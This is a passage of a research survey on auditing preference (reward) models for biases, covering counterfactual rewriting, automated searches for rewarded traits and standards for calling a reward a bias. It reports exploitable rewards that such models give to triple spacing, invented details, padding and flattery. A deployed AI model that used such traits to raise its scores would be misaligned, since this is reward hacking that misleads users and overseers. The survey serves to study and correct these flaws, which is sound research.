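Reber and colleagues spent only about $60 to rewrite each of 25,000 film reviews twice. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same procedure to make their pairs. One rewrite strengthened a trait, and a second then removed it to produce a new base answer.

### Other safeguards

Wang and colleagues tried to prevent unwanted changes rather than cancel them out. They asked the rewriter for minimal edits and told it not to correct mistakes or improve anything else unless the trait required it. They also used three rewriters from different developers: GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. If one tends to add warmth and another tends to remove it, an effect that appears with all three is unlikely to come from warmth.

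Even when rewriters agree, a habit they all share could explain the differences in score, and correcting typos is probably such a habit. The score differences from the three rewriters were positively correlated across answers. We would expect this if the trait had a real effect, but also if the rewriters fixed the same errors in the same answers.

They also had GPT-5-mini rate from 1 to 10 whether each pair differed only in the intended trait, and most pairs got a 9 or 10. In a blind test, a language model had to work out what had changed in some of the pairs without being told the trait, and another model judged most of its guesses essentially correct. The blind test is more convincing because the model could easily have guessed a large unintended change instead of the trait. A small one could still go unnoticed in both tests. GPT-5-mini was also one of the rewriters, so it may have overlooked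 the kinds of change it tends to make.

A short script can sometimes replace the rewriter. *VoirDire* (2026), which studies language models as judges, uses fixed transformations for some edits and a small Llama model for others. It accepts a pair only if the new text meets set conditions, including limits on length and word overlap with the original. A script that deletes bullet symbols and joins the lines won't also fix typos, as a rewriter might. But it may leave a clumsy paragraph, which the preference model may then penalise for its clumsiness.

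Testing a trait in both directions guards against rewriters that improve any text they edit. *RewardExplainer* takes two answers to a prompt, adds the trait to the lower-scoring one and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the trait is rewarded, the first change should raise the score and the second should lower it. A rewriter that always polishes the text makes the first result more likely and the second less likely, so a trait that passes both tests has stronger support. When GPT-4o proposed traits to explain FsfairX's choices, 45.6% passed when added, 43.5% when removed, and 35.6% both times. Passing both tests on a single pair of answers isn't proof, because a trait with no effect would do so about a quarter of the time if rewriting moved scores up or down at random.

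Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, propose comparing the edit under test with a harmless one. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed the answer in 14.1%, so the first figure alone does not show bias. They recommend a paraphrase that alters about the same share of the text as the tested edit, because larger edits are likely to change the output more.

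This problem is worse for measures that count any change in score than for an average of score differences, where random rises and falls cancel out. But the average still includes any systematic rise. If rewriting plain answers raised their scores by an average of 0.2 points without bullets and 0.7 points with them, an auditor should attribute only 0.5 points to the bullets. A paraphrase baseline would reveal the systematic rise even when a second rewrite is impractical.

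### Traits that cannot be changed alone

All these methods assume that an answer could exist with one trait changed and everything else the same. For many traits, it's hard to say what that answer would be. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, point out how difficult it is to turn a response of length 100 into a counterfactual one of length 50. Shortening the response means removing content, which may have affected the score. Bharadwaj and colleagues' illustration of added length has the same problem in reverse. The short answer lists three benefits of exercise, but the long one also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so it adds claims as well as length.

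Some answers can't be rewritten naturally to have the trait. When GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes in a negative tone, it produced a question about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading samples, and use only datasets in which the trait makes sense throughout. They acknowledge that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective, because there is no correct counterfactual to compare it with.

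Yang and colleagues raise a general form of this objection, that every edit to a text is a compound treatment because it changes the trait along with particular words, the grammar and whatever else those words convey. "The effect of hedging" therefore has no single value unless every way of adding a hedge has the same effect. They take three possible replies from causal inference. An auditor can define the change more narrowly, for instance by replacing "longer" with "gives each tip twice". An auditor can also make the change in several ways and show that the results agree, which is one use for several rewriters. Or the auditor can accept an average over the versions the rewriter produced, and report it as an average. Yang and colleagues choose the third, so their tests concern the edits they made rather than gender or tone in the abstract.

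The first reply is nearly a complete answer for a narrow formatting trait, because two versions of the sleep advice can contain the same words and differ only in bullet symbols and line breaks. It works much less well for helpfulness, where a narrower instruction such as "add relevant information" changes the trait under study. Reber and colleagues accept this and treat the wording of the instruction as part of the trait's definition.

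The auditor also has to decide what "everything else" includes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines an ideal counterfactual as one that changes an attribute and lets other features change as a result. Under that definition, an answer that becomes more detailed may also become longer. But Bharadwaj and colleagues want two responses that differ in jargon to be roughly equal in length. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they can give different effects for the same trait, so a result is hard to interpret unless the auditor reports which features the rewriter had to hold fixed. *Causal Rubrics* also treats perfect counterfactual texts as out of reach and uses a language model's rewrites as approximations.

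*Beyond Reward Hacking* avoids rewriting by using a statistical condition. It argues that if changing a trait never changes the score, the scores should be statistically independent of the trait, and developers can train a preference model towards that independence. The argument relies on a causal diagram in which the parts of an answer that the trait doesn't influence are also independent of it. The toy answers violate this assumption. Even if bullets were worth nothing, bulleted answers would score one point higher on average because more of them are complete. Training the preference model to remove that difference would make it less sensitive to completeness.

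## How a list of traits is drawn up

Auditors need to name a trait before they can measure its effect on the score. Some write their list before looking at the preference model. Others search for traits, usually by having a language model read scored answers and suggest what the high-scoring ones share. A list written in advance makes it easy to compare models, but it contains only traits that somebody already suspected. A search can reveal unexpected rewards, such as one for triple spaces between words, but it also turns up many coincidences that the auditor has to rule out.

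### Lists fixed in advance

Many fixed lists come from earlier research on the same problem. The seven traits in *BIASREDUCER*, for example, draw on studies that found preference models and judges respond to such features. A list made this way covers known problems but can't reveal new ones.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) takes its word lists from psychology. One list, the Big Two, sorts words into agency (pursuing individual goals, as in "success" and "skills") and communion (forming and keeping relationships, as in "love" and "friends"). Ten leading open preference models each scored 263 of the listed words as replies to 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the versions asked for the worst thing. The researchers then compared where the two groups of words ranked.

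Preference models built from Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than those built from Google's Gemma, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, which wouldn't happen if the models gave certain words high scores whatever the question. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. They are relative differences, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among the ten highest-scoring replies (3.67 against 2.33 on average). The Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

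With only ten models, the two families might have differed for some other reason, such as their preference data. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own preference models from both families on identical data, and the difference persisted. They also found it in the original language models, before any preference training, by measuring the probability each one assigned to 82 nouns from the list as replies. All of these comparisons depended on using the same words, because ten separate searches might have produced lists with no trait in common.

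A short list also gives each test more statistical power. Suppose an auditor tests seven traits and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each trait has to reach p < 0.007. With 320 traits, the threshold falls to about 0.00016. To keep an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size, the auditor needs about 1.8 times as many counterfactual pairs per trait, and more than 80 times as many in total.

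Fixed lists explain particular scores less well than traits described freely. *RewardExplainer* compares its method with an older one that uses a predefined list of traits. For each pair of answers scored by FsfairX, GPT-4o picked three traits from the list that might explain the difference in scores. These traits passed the test of adding and removing the trait in both directions in 21% of cases, compared with 36% for traits that GPT-4o described in its own words.

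Adding a listed trait raised the score in only 27% of cases, far below the 50% that random changes would give. Part of that shortfall may come from the test, which discards any trait that isn't clearly stronger in the higher-scoring answer. Many of the listed traits may therefore have failed before any rewriting took place. That would still be a weakness of the list, because it would mean that the list often left out what distinguished the two answers.

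### A search, step by step

Wang and colleagues (ICML 2026) search for traits that raise the preference model's score on average when added to a response, even though a judge chooses the version with the trait less than half of the time. The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, used in place of human readers.

The researchers began the search by creating prompts. They wrote 20 topics by hand, from Python debugging to the meaning of dreams, after finding it difficult to extract coherent topics from public chat logs. For each topic, one language model invented situations in which a user might ask about it, and another wrote several prompts for each situation. The researchers ran a separate search for each topic because a preference model may reward a trait on only one topic.

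Six open chatbots, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, then answer the prompts, and the preference model under audit scores the answers. A language model reads several answers to one prompt, sorted by score, and proposes traits that might explain the order. The instructions don't mention preference models or their biases, because the language model might then repeat biases described in its training data. The researchers also reverse the scores and ask what the answers that now appear to score lowest have in common. This primes the language model to describe features of the preference model's favored answers that a reader might dislike.

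This produces about 250 proposals, many of which say the same thing in different words. A language model groups them by meaning and keeps one from each group, which gives a starting population of up to 64 traits. Wang and colleagues found that the model grouped proposals more accurately than the standard method of comparing numerical representations of the texts.

The researchers then test each trait on a small batch of prompts (16 in the first round and 32 in later ones). GPT-5-mini adds the trait to answers, and the preference model scores the results. The researchers drop up to 40% of the traits, those that raise the score least. The judge then compares the remaining pairs, and the researchers drop up to another 30% of traits because the judge rates them too favorably.

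The search compares traits by how much they raise the score and how rarely the judge chooses them. One trait beats another if it does better on both measures. The traits that no other trait beats form the Pareto frontier, and the search keeps the 16 traits on or nearest to it. A trait that raises the score only modestly can therefore be kept if the judge almost never chooses it.

A language model is then given the earlier versions and their results, and writes four variations of each surviving trait. The variations and the traits they are based on all go through the next round. After five rounds and about 320 traits, the ten best go on to validation.

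Validation uses prompts that were not used in the search, and three rewriters instead of one. A trait passes if it raises the score and the judge disfavours it, with both results significant at 5% after a Bonferroni correction. Because the prompts are new, the correction only has to cover the traits that reach this stage, not all 320. If ten traits reach it, each must have p < 0.005, which is close to the threshold for a fixed list of seven. Usually between zero and five traits per topic pass. The researchers then remove near-duplicates by hand, and any trait they don't think people would mind.

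A final test uses a third set of prompts. It computes a p-value for each of the three rewriters, doubles the middle p-value, and multiplies the result by the number of traits tested. A trait must therefore show a clear effect with at least two rewriters, so one careless rewriter can't produce a finding. The threshold is 1% for both the preference model and the judge.

### What the search found in Skywork-V2-8B

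The search on Skywork-V2-8B produced 17 candidate traits from 7 of the 20 topics. Ten of the traits met both criteria of the final test. The other seven may still be real, since the test is strict.

A single typo in one of the sampled answers to questions about politics set off the series of rewordings that ended in triple spaces.

The two earliest versions of the trait, spelling errors and repeated words, lowered the score, so a search based only on the score would probably have dropped this line early. They presumably survived because the judge chose responses with spelling errors only 6% of the time and those with repeated words never. Triple spaces raised the score less than "extra spacing" did, but the judge chose them in 3% of pairs instead of 22%. Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on other topics, and the preference model rewarded them on most, but not all, of the topics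 where users wanted ordinary conversational text.

On prompts about invented events, the search proposed only a narrow trait, a quotation from a named official. The researchers had to write the broader trait, invented details, by hand. That trait was worth 2.52 points, though the judge chose the fabricated version in 15.6% of pairs. Wang and colleagues recommend reading the traits and pairs at the end of a search, because a trait can pass every test and still poorly describe what the model rewards.

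The researchers also tested a fixed list of seven formatting traits, which is how they found the reward for lists on how-to questions. On the broader mixture of prompts, only bold text raised the score.

How-to guides were also one of the 20 topics in the search, but none of the 17 candidates came from them. This is probably because the judge prefers lists in how-to guides too, in which case the search would discard that trait. Style can therefore affect the scores on a topic even when the search finds no candidates there.

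### Planted biases and rare traits

To see what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted rewards for three traits: opening with a filler such as "Sure", using section headings, and using lists. They made two copies of a preference model's scores, one standing in for the preference model under audit and the other for the judge. Whenever an answer had the trait, they added a fixed bonus to its score in one copy and subtracted the same amount in the other. They also added random noise to both copies to imitate the effect of everything else in an answer. Then they checked whether the language model would propose the planted trait.

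The language model often proposed filler openings even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. The researchers conclude that it doesn't rely strictly on which traits separate high scores from low ones. It may propose filler openings because they look like they could matter. If so, the result is less reassuring for odd traits such as triple spacing, which a language model is unlikely to guess. The test also covered only the proposals, so it doesn't measure how many real biases the later rounds discard.

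The language model found the planted trait much more often when many of the answers had it and many didn't, though each condition had only ten runs, so the exact rates are uncertain. Rare traits are hard to find because the language model seldom sees them. If 1% of answers have a trait and the language model reads eight answers at a time, 92% of those groups will contain no example of it. A trait that every answer has is just as hard to notice, because it can't explain any difference in score.

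Rewording lets the search find traits that no sampled answer has, such as triple spaces. In another comparison, the researchers used 320 traits in each version of the search, spread over five rounds, three rounds or one. Five rounds gave the best results and one round the worst, but they ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any traits to compare. Rewording still has to start from a similar trait, so if a preference model rewarded rhyme and none of the six chatbots ever rhymed, the search would find that trait only by luck.

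### Training a model to propose traits

*RewardExplainer* describes how to train a language model to propose better traits for a given preference model. GPT-4o first explains why one answer scored higher than another, and a smaller language model learns to imitate these explanations. The smaller model then proposes several traits for each new pair of answers. Traits that pass the test of adding and removing them serve as good examples in further training, and the rest as bad ones, which makes the model more likely to propose traits like the good ones.

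With FsfairX as the preference model and an explainer with 4 billion parameters, this last stage raised the share of proposals that passed in both directions from 32% to 48%. The test used 300 pairs that the explainer hadn't seen in training. About half of the proposals still failed, so an auditor can't treat a proposal as a finding without testing it.

The researchers obtained six candidate biases from 50 pairs scored by another preference model, RM-Mistral-7B. They include padding, restating details that the user has already given, using firmer wording (such as "you should expect" in place of "you can expect"), and adding a precise statement of uncertainty. In the example of the last, a forecast of 70% accuracy gains the words "with roughly 80–90% confidence". Nothing in the prompt supports this added claim, so the reward is partly for a change in content.

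GPT-5.5 grouped the explanations and filtered out those that didn't look like biases. The evidence for the six traits is weaker than for the ten from Wang and colleagues' search, which each had to pass significance tests on new prompts. A retraining experiment gives some support, since fine-tuning RM-Mistral-7B on examples that penalised the six traits raised its average on a reward-hacking benchmark from 70.2 to 78.7. But the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so targeting these traits accounts for only about 2.5 points of the gain.

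### Traits written as code

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model write each proposed trait as a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. The method is designed for text classifiers, such as models that decide whether one sentence contradicts another. The language model receives the texts without their labels, so it can't fit its proposals to them. A second language model checks each line of code on real examples and sends faulty code back for repair.

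Once the traits are written as code, testing them for correlation takes almost no compute. Ravuru and Srivastava run every trait on thousands of texts, look for traits associated with a label, and require each association to reappear in held-out texts. They use a correction that limits the expected share of false associations among those reported. It is more lenient than the Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of reporting even one false association.

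They then edit the trait out of some texts to see whether the classifier's prediction changes, because a pattern in the data may have no influence on the model. Of ten patterns that had passed the statistical tests, the edits confirmed nine for the classifier BERT but only six for RoBERTa, which was trained on the same data. The evidence on preference models so far doesn't include such edits. Ravuru and Srivastava applied only the proposal and correlation steps to RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers. Those steps can find patterns that accompany preferred answers in the benchmark, but they can't establish that any preference model rewards them.

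Code suits triple spacing perfectly. It suits flattery badly, for the same reason that word lists do.

### Reading traits from inside a network

Sparse autoencoders produce candidate traits without anyone proposing them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses the internal numbers of a larger one as a set of features, only a few of which are active for any given text. The auditor names each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. If the features come from a preference model and the auditor has access to its weights, the auditor can also switch a feature off and see how the score changes.

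The preference model in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* has too many features for people to name by hand, so GPT-4o named them from the texts that activated them. One feature responds to calculation and programming, and another to privacy and respectful communication. Both are closer to subjects than to stylistic traits. Wang and colleagues looked for undesirable features that raise the score. This was less successful than their search, but they still consider the approach worth pursuing.

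In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied the technique to preference data instead of a preference model. For each pair of answers, they subtracted one answer's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then reduced these differences to 32 features per dataset, with about four active for each pair. GPT-5 named each feature from five pairs. To check the name, a smaller model used it to label up to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept only features whose labels significantly matched their activity after a Bonferroni correction. They then used a regression that controlled for length to estimate how each feature affected people's choices.

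Among votes from LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. Across seven datasets, a few dozen named features recovered on average 67% of the predictive signal that a trained preference model found in the same data. The rest may include factual accuracy, which embeddings probably don't capture, so Movva and colleagues had excluded questions with objectively correct answers.

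The trait names still need interpretation. In one dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The pairs suggested that this happened because sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked, rather than because of hostility to environmental concerns.

Preference models can pick up the trait preferences in their training data. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which people had most clearly rejected a refusal, then trained a small preference model on the resulting data. Accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. The annotators' dislike of refusals had evidently shaped the original model. But the data can reveal a preference only for traits that differ between the two answers, so this approach also misses traits that almost no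 answer has.

### Scoring every one-word reply

An auditor can test every possible reply if the replies are short enough. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten preference models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to a question about the greatest thing ever. The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens for a Gemma-based model and 128,000 for one based on Llama 3, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code. Because the method doesn't rely on a chatbot to produce the replies, it also tests rare ones.

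The top replies differed sharply between models. One developer trained two preference models on the same data, but the one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one based on Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom". The word-list study began from this observation. The models also overvalued common tokens. Some gave very low scores to words for identity groups, including "Jews" and "Black people". Christian and colleagues think this may be a side effect of training models to avoid harmful text.

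The scores are exact, so identifying the top reply for a given question doesn't require a significance test. Movva and colleagues point out that it is much less clear what the scores imply about ordinary answers. A single token can't contain a bulleted list or a hedge. Testing every two-token reply for a Gemma-based model would take about 65 billion scores, so the researchers used a guided search for longer replies, which isn't guaranteed to find everything.

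### Access, reach and false finds

The routes differ most in the access they need and in how they rule out coincidences.

| Route | Access needed | What it can find | Check against false finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of traits | Scores | Traits already on the list | Few tests, so a mild correction is enough |
| Psychological word lists | Scores for single words | Differences between models in the values the words express | Corrected tests; questions reversed to ask for the worst thing |
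| Wang and colleagues' search | Scores, plus a judge | Describable traits that the judge dislikes, if they or something similar occur in sampled answers | New prompts, three rewriters, Bonferroni correction, reading by hand |
| *RewardExplainer* | Many scores, to train the explainer | Traits that distinguish particular pairs of answers | Adding and removing the trait |
| *UNMASK* | Labelled texts; the model's outputs for the editing step | Patterns that a line of code can detect | Repetition on held-out texts, then edits |
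| Sparse autoencoder on preference data | Answers and people's choices | Recurring differences between answers, including unsuspected ones | Checking each name on other pairs; control for length |
| Sparse autoencoder inside the model | The model's weights | Features that the network represents internally | Switching the feature off |
| Every one-word reply | Scores for the whole vocabulary | Any reply of one token | No sampling error, but doubtful relevance to longer answers |

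A developer with the weights and the training data can use all of these methods. An outside auditor who can only submit answers and read scores can still use a fixed list, Wang and colleagues' search or *RewardExplainer*.

An auditor can also reuse the output of a search as a fixed list. Wang and colleagues examined only the Skywork-V2 family of preference models, because calling the judge so many times was expensive, and their results don't show whether other models reward triple spaces. An auditor could find out without another search by testing the same 17 descriptions on any other preference model, with the same prompts and far fewer tests to correct for.

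## When a rewarded trait is a bias

To call a reward a bias, an auditor has to show that the preference model rewards the trait and that the reward is unjustified under some standard outside the model. Counterfactual pairs can show that the model rewards the trait but not whether it should, so they aren't enough to establish a bias.

Published audits take their standard from human raters, from a judge, or from a rule that the auditor writes down, such as "a correct answer should outscore a wrong one". The same reward can be a bias by one standard and not by another. If most people choose the sleep answer with bullets, a reward for bullets matches their preference but breaks a rule that the same words should always get the same score. A standard can also support some reward for a trait, but less than the model gives.

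### Human raters as the standard

Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people to judge the same counterfactual pairs that they gave to the preference models. They studied five traits (length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), with 100 pairs for each. For length, structure and jargon, they took short questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy, and for vagueness, they used questions about language-technology research. Three people compared the two answers in each pair, and the majority choice served as the standard. The four preference models were all trained on Skywork, an open collection of comparisons.

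The study reports two measures. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which the preference model scores the version with more of the trait higher. *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority choose different versions:

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|,

where mᵢ is 1 if the model scores the version with the trait higher in pair i, hᵢ is 1 if most raters chose that version, and both are otherwise 0.

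Across the five traits, the preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The rate was over 50% for vagueness and jargon but only about 15% for structure. The models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, by far the highest skew of any trait, but people chose that version about as often. An auditor who looked only at what the models reward would therefore have ranked structure as the largest bias, even though it is the smallest when measured by disagreement with the human majority.

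Length is a clearer case of bias. The models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, but people chose it in only 33.7%. The models slightly disfavoured jargon, scoring the jargon version higher in 47.5% of pairs, but people chose it in only 20.9%, so the models penalise jargon too little.

Models can also match the human skew and still be badly miscalibrated. On sycophancy, the models' skew was close to the human rate of about 50%, but they often favored flattery in different pairs than people did. They disagreed with the majority in 40.6% of pairs, while tossing a coin for each pair would have produced disagreement in about half. Disagreement was low for structure, but mostly because the models and the raters shared a preference for lists. If each had picked the structured version at random in 89.5% of pairs, they would have disagreed in only 19%. The low figure is therefore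 weak evidence that the models can recognize when a list is unwelcome.

### How far three votes can be trusted

The raters often disagreed. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one pair as two-thirds, leaving out pairs with no majority. Three raters choosing at random between the two responses would be unanimous in a quarter of pairs and score 75%. The study's raters scored 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, though they could also call a tie, which makes unanimity a little rarer. For these two traits, the majority in any single pair is therefore close to random. Agreement was higher for jargon (77.3%), structure (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%).

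The overall figure of 39.4% is not an error rate, because this noise would give even a perfect preference model some miscalibration. Suppose 60% of all people would choose the longer version in every pair. A model that had learned this exactly would always score the longer version higher. But a majority of three randomly chosen raters would pick the shorter version in 35% of pairs, so the model would have a miscalibration of 35% with no mistakes.

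Noise can't explain every difference between the models and the raters, though. It pulls the raters' measured rate towards 50%, but on jargon the models are nearer to 50% than the raters are, and on length the two are on opposite sides of 50%. Those two differences are probably real.

The evidence on vagueness has other weaknesses. Three of the study's authors did the rating because the questions needed specialist knowledge, and their paper treats a preference for vague answers to such questions as a clear flaw. In the longer of the two printed examples, the excerpted specific answer is in prose and the vague one is a series of labelled points, so the models' strong preference for structure could account for part of the result.

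Human choices also depend on who the raters are. The people who judged jargon came from an online panel in the United States and Britain, but the rewriting instructions specified jargon for a technically proficient audience. Engineers might well have chosen differently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that the same rater's preferences may shift with the state they are in.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, show that the preference for agreeable answers varies with the source of the choices. They used a language model to grade how far each answer in three datasets of human choices agreed with the user's claims. They then computed how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers imagined that they had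 written the requests. It was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries to study diverse values.

The datasets diverged most where agreement was inappropriate. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A preference model that rewards agreement with such claims would match the Chatbot Arena voters and contradict the Community Alignment raters. (These are ordinary answers and not counterfactual pairs, so other differences between the answers may contribute.)

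### How training data produces the reward

A preference model can learn to reward a trait that its own raters wouldn't endorse. In the Skywork comparisons where only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. That imbalance is much weaker than the 65.5% for lists, but people shown jargon in isolation rejected it about four times out of five. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a trait is more noticeable when nothing else differs, whereas in ordinary answers it comes with other features. Knowledgeable answers may use more technical terms, so the annotators could have been choosing answers for their knowledge while the preference model learned to reward the vocabulary.

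The correlations fit this account. On the counterfactual pairs, having more of a trait correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the preference model's.

A bias toward agreeing with the user may arise in the same way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that some of the more consistent preferences for agreeable answers occurred where the user was right. For valid factual claims, the difference was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. Raters are right to reward agreement with true claims, but a preference model trained on many such comparisons may learn to reward agreement in general.

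Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, examined which comparisons a preference model can get right without having seen them. They trained the same small model on 25 subsets of a dataset, with each comparison appearing in 20 of them. For each comparison, they averaged the probability that the models trained on it gave to the human choice, then subtracted the average for the models not trained on it. If those averages are 0.95 and 0.40, the difference is 0.55, and the models have largely memorised the comparison. If they are 0.95 and 0.93, the models could predict the choice from what they had learned elsewhere.

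The models could usually predict a choice they hadn't seen when people had chosen the longer or more complex answer. When people had chosen the simpler one, the models tended to get it right only after training on that comparison. In PRISM, one of the two datasets, the most heavily memorised comparisons were ones where people had chosen a brief answer, sometimes a single word. The models also predicted that people would prefer an answer that does what the user asked, and had to memorise the cases where people preferred a refusal. On new comparisons, the models therefore favour longer and more compliant answers, even where the raters would have preferred a shorter answer or a refusal.

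Verhoeven and colleagues also found shortcuts unrelated to answer quality. PRISM contains answers from 21 chatbots, and the identity of the chatbot predicted the models' performance better than any of the traits did. The models seem to have learned to recognise the writing of chatbots that people liked and to score it highly. In the other dataset, Community Alignment, the models memorised the choices of people with no more than secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. These shortcuts weaken the human standard as a test, because a preference model can agree with held-out choices from the same dataset by recognising which chatbot wrote the answer. The findings are associations, as the paper acknowledges, and the estimates are noisy because each comparison was absent from only five subsets.

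Changing the training data gives more direct evidence. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork comparisons in which neither answer had a given trait and had GPT-4o add the trait to the rejected answer. They kept that answer as the rejected one, and the label is still right because the answer was already worse. Since the added trait appears only in the rejected answers, the model learns to stop rewarding it. Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 examples per trait, including some ordinary comparisons for balance, lowered average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark for preference models, barely changed.

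Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement with people fell by 22.7 and 17.0 points. The 95% intervals for the changes in the other three traits all include zero. The experiment shows that a small amount of data can remove a reward, but it doesn't prove that the original imbalance created the reward.

### A judge as the standard

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so many audits ask a language model which answer is better. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three such judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the same pairs. The judges chose the flattering version in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. They also differed from people on length and vagueness. All three are older models, and newer judges may do better, but an auditor would need to check.

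An audit that uses a judge biased towards flattery can miss the same bias in a preference model. Suppose the model scores the flattering version higher in 80% of pairs, far more often than people prefer it. If the judge also picks the flattering version in 80% of pairs, the audit will find no bias. If the developer then retrained the model to match people, the same audit would show a new bias against flattery.

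A judge's bias towards a trait mostly causes the audit to miss that trait, not to report others wrongly. The automated search that found the reward for triple spaces keeps a trait only if the judge usually rejects it. If the judge favors flattery too much, the search will tend to discard flattery even when the preference model rewards it. But the judge has no known bias against the traits that the search does report. Its leniency towards flattery is therefore a reason to doubt the result when the search doesn't report flattery, but much less of a reason to doubt the finding about triple spaces.

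A judge may reward a trait even when told to disapprove of it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used Google's Gemma to choose between answers, guided by Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its chatbot should behave. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a preference model whose score is a weighted sum of named behaviours, and sycophancy received a positive weight. They also fitted a version in which undesirable behaviours could not receive a positive weight, which solves the problem by using a written rule to override the judge's choices.

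Well-meant grading instructions can lead a judge to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They wrote grading instructions that emphasised each value and matching ones that suppressed it, then trained small Llama chatbots on the resulting grades. After 1,000 steps, chatbots trained with the emphasised values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect is modest given that they picked the values to produce it, and randomly chosen values produced both increases and decreases. Still, two auditors who describe a "supportive" answer differently to the same judge may be using different standards.

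### A rule as the standard

An auditor doesn't need raters or judges for questions with a known answer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) specify what scores an unbiased preference model should give and count how often five real models give different scores. One of the five, DeBERTa, is from 2023, and the other four are recent models that score near the top of a public leaderboard.

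To test length, the researchers used school mathematics problems. A small Llama chatbot solved each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution and one wrong one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same chatbot then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The rule requires that the correct solution beat the wrong one as often when padded as when concise, but not that the preference model be indifferent to length.

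The results for length are in the first two columns of figures below, with two further tests beside them.

| Preference model | Concise correct solution beats wrong one | Padded correct solution beats wrong one | Loss of accuracy when correct answer is hedged (points) | Sides with user's wrong answer | Sides with user's right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% | 60.2% |
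| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% | 89.3% |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards longer solutions. It can't distinguish a correct solution from a wrong one of similar length, and it appears to succeed with padded solutions because of the padding. The four newer models are biased towards shorter solutions. AllenAI-Llama-8B loses 25 percentage points of accuracy when the correct solution is long, so it often prefers a short wrong solution to a long correct one.

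Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the developers of the newer models curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. That is plausible, but the study doesn't compare models trained with and without the curation. The padding may also explain part of the result. The researchers told the small chatbot to keep the same answer, but it could have introduced mistakes, which would justify a lower score.

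In an uncontrolled comparison, however, the same four models tend to give longer answers higher scores. Across the varied answers in the benchmark RewardBench2, the rank correlations between score and length are between 0.27 and 0.47. Longer answers in a mixed collection are often better, so models can show this positive correlation and still penalize padding in mathematics. An auditor who had only the RewardBench2 figures would report that the models reward length and might recommend correcting this further.

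### Hedges and wrong suggestions

To test hedging, Fein and colleagues compared answers of the form "The answer is X" with the same answers after an opening that admits to not being entirely sure. Write C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one, and +U for added uncertainty. For a preference model that is able to do the task, their rule is

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I).

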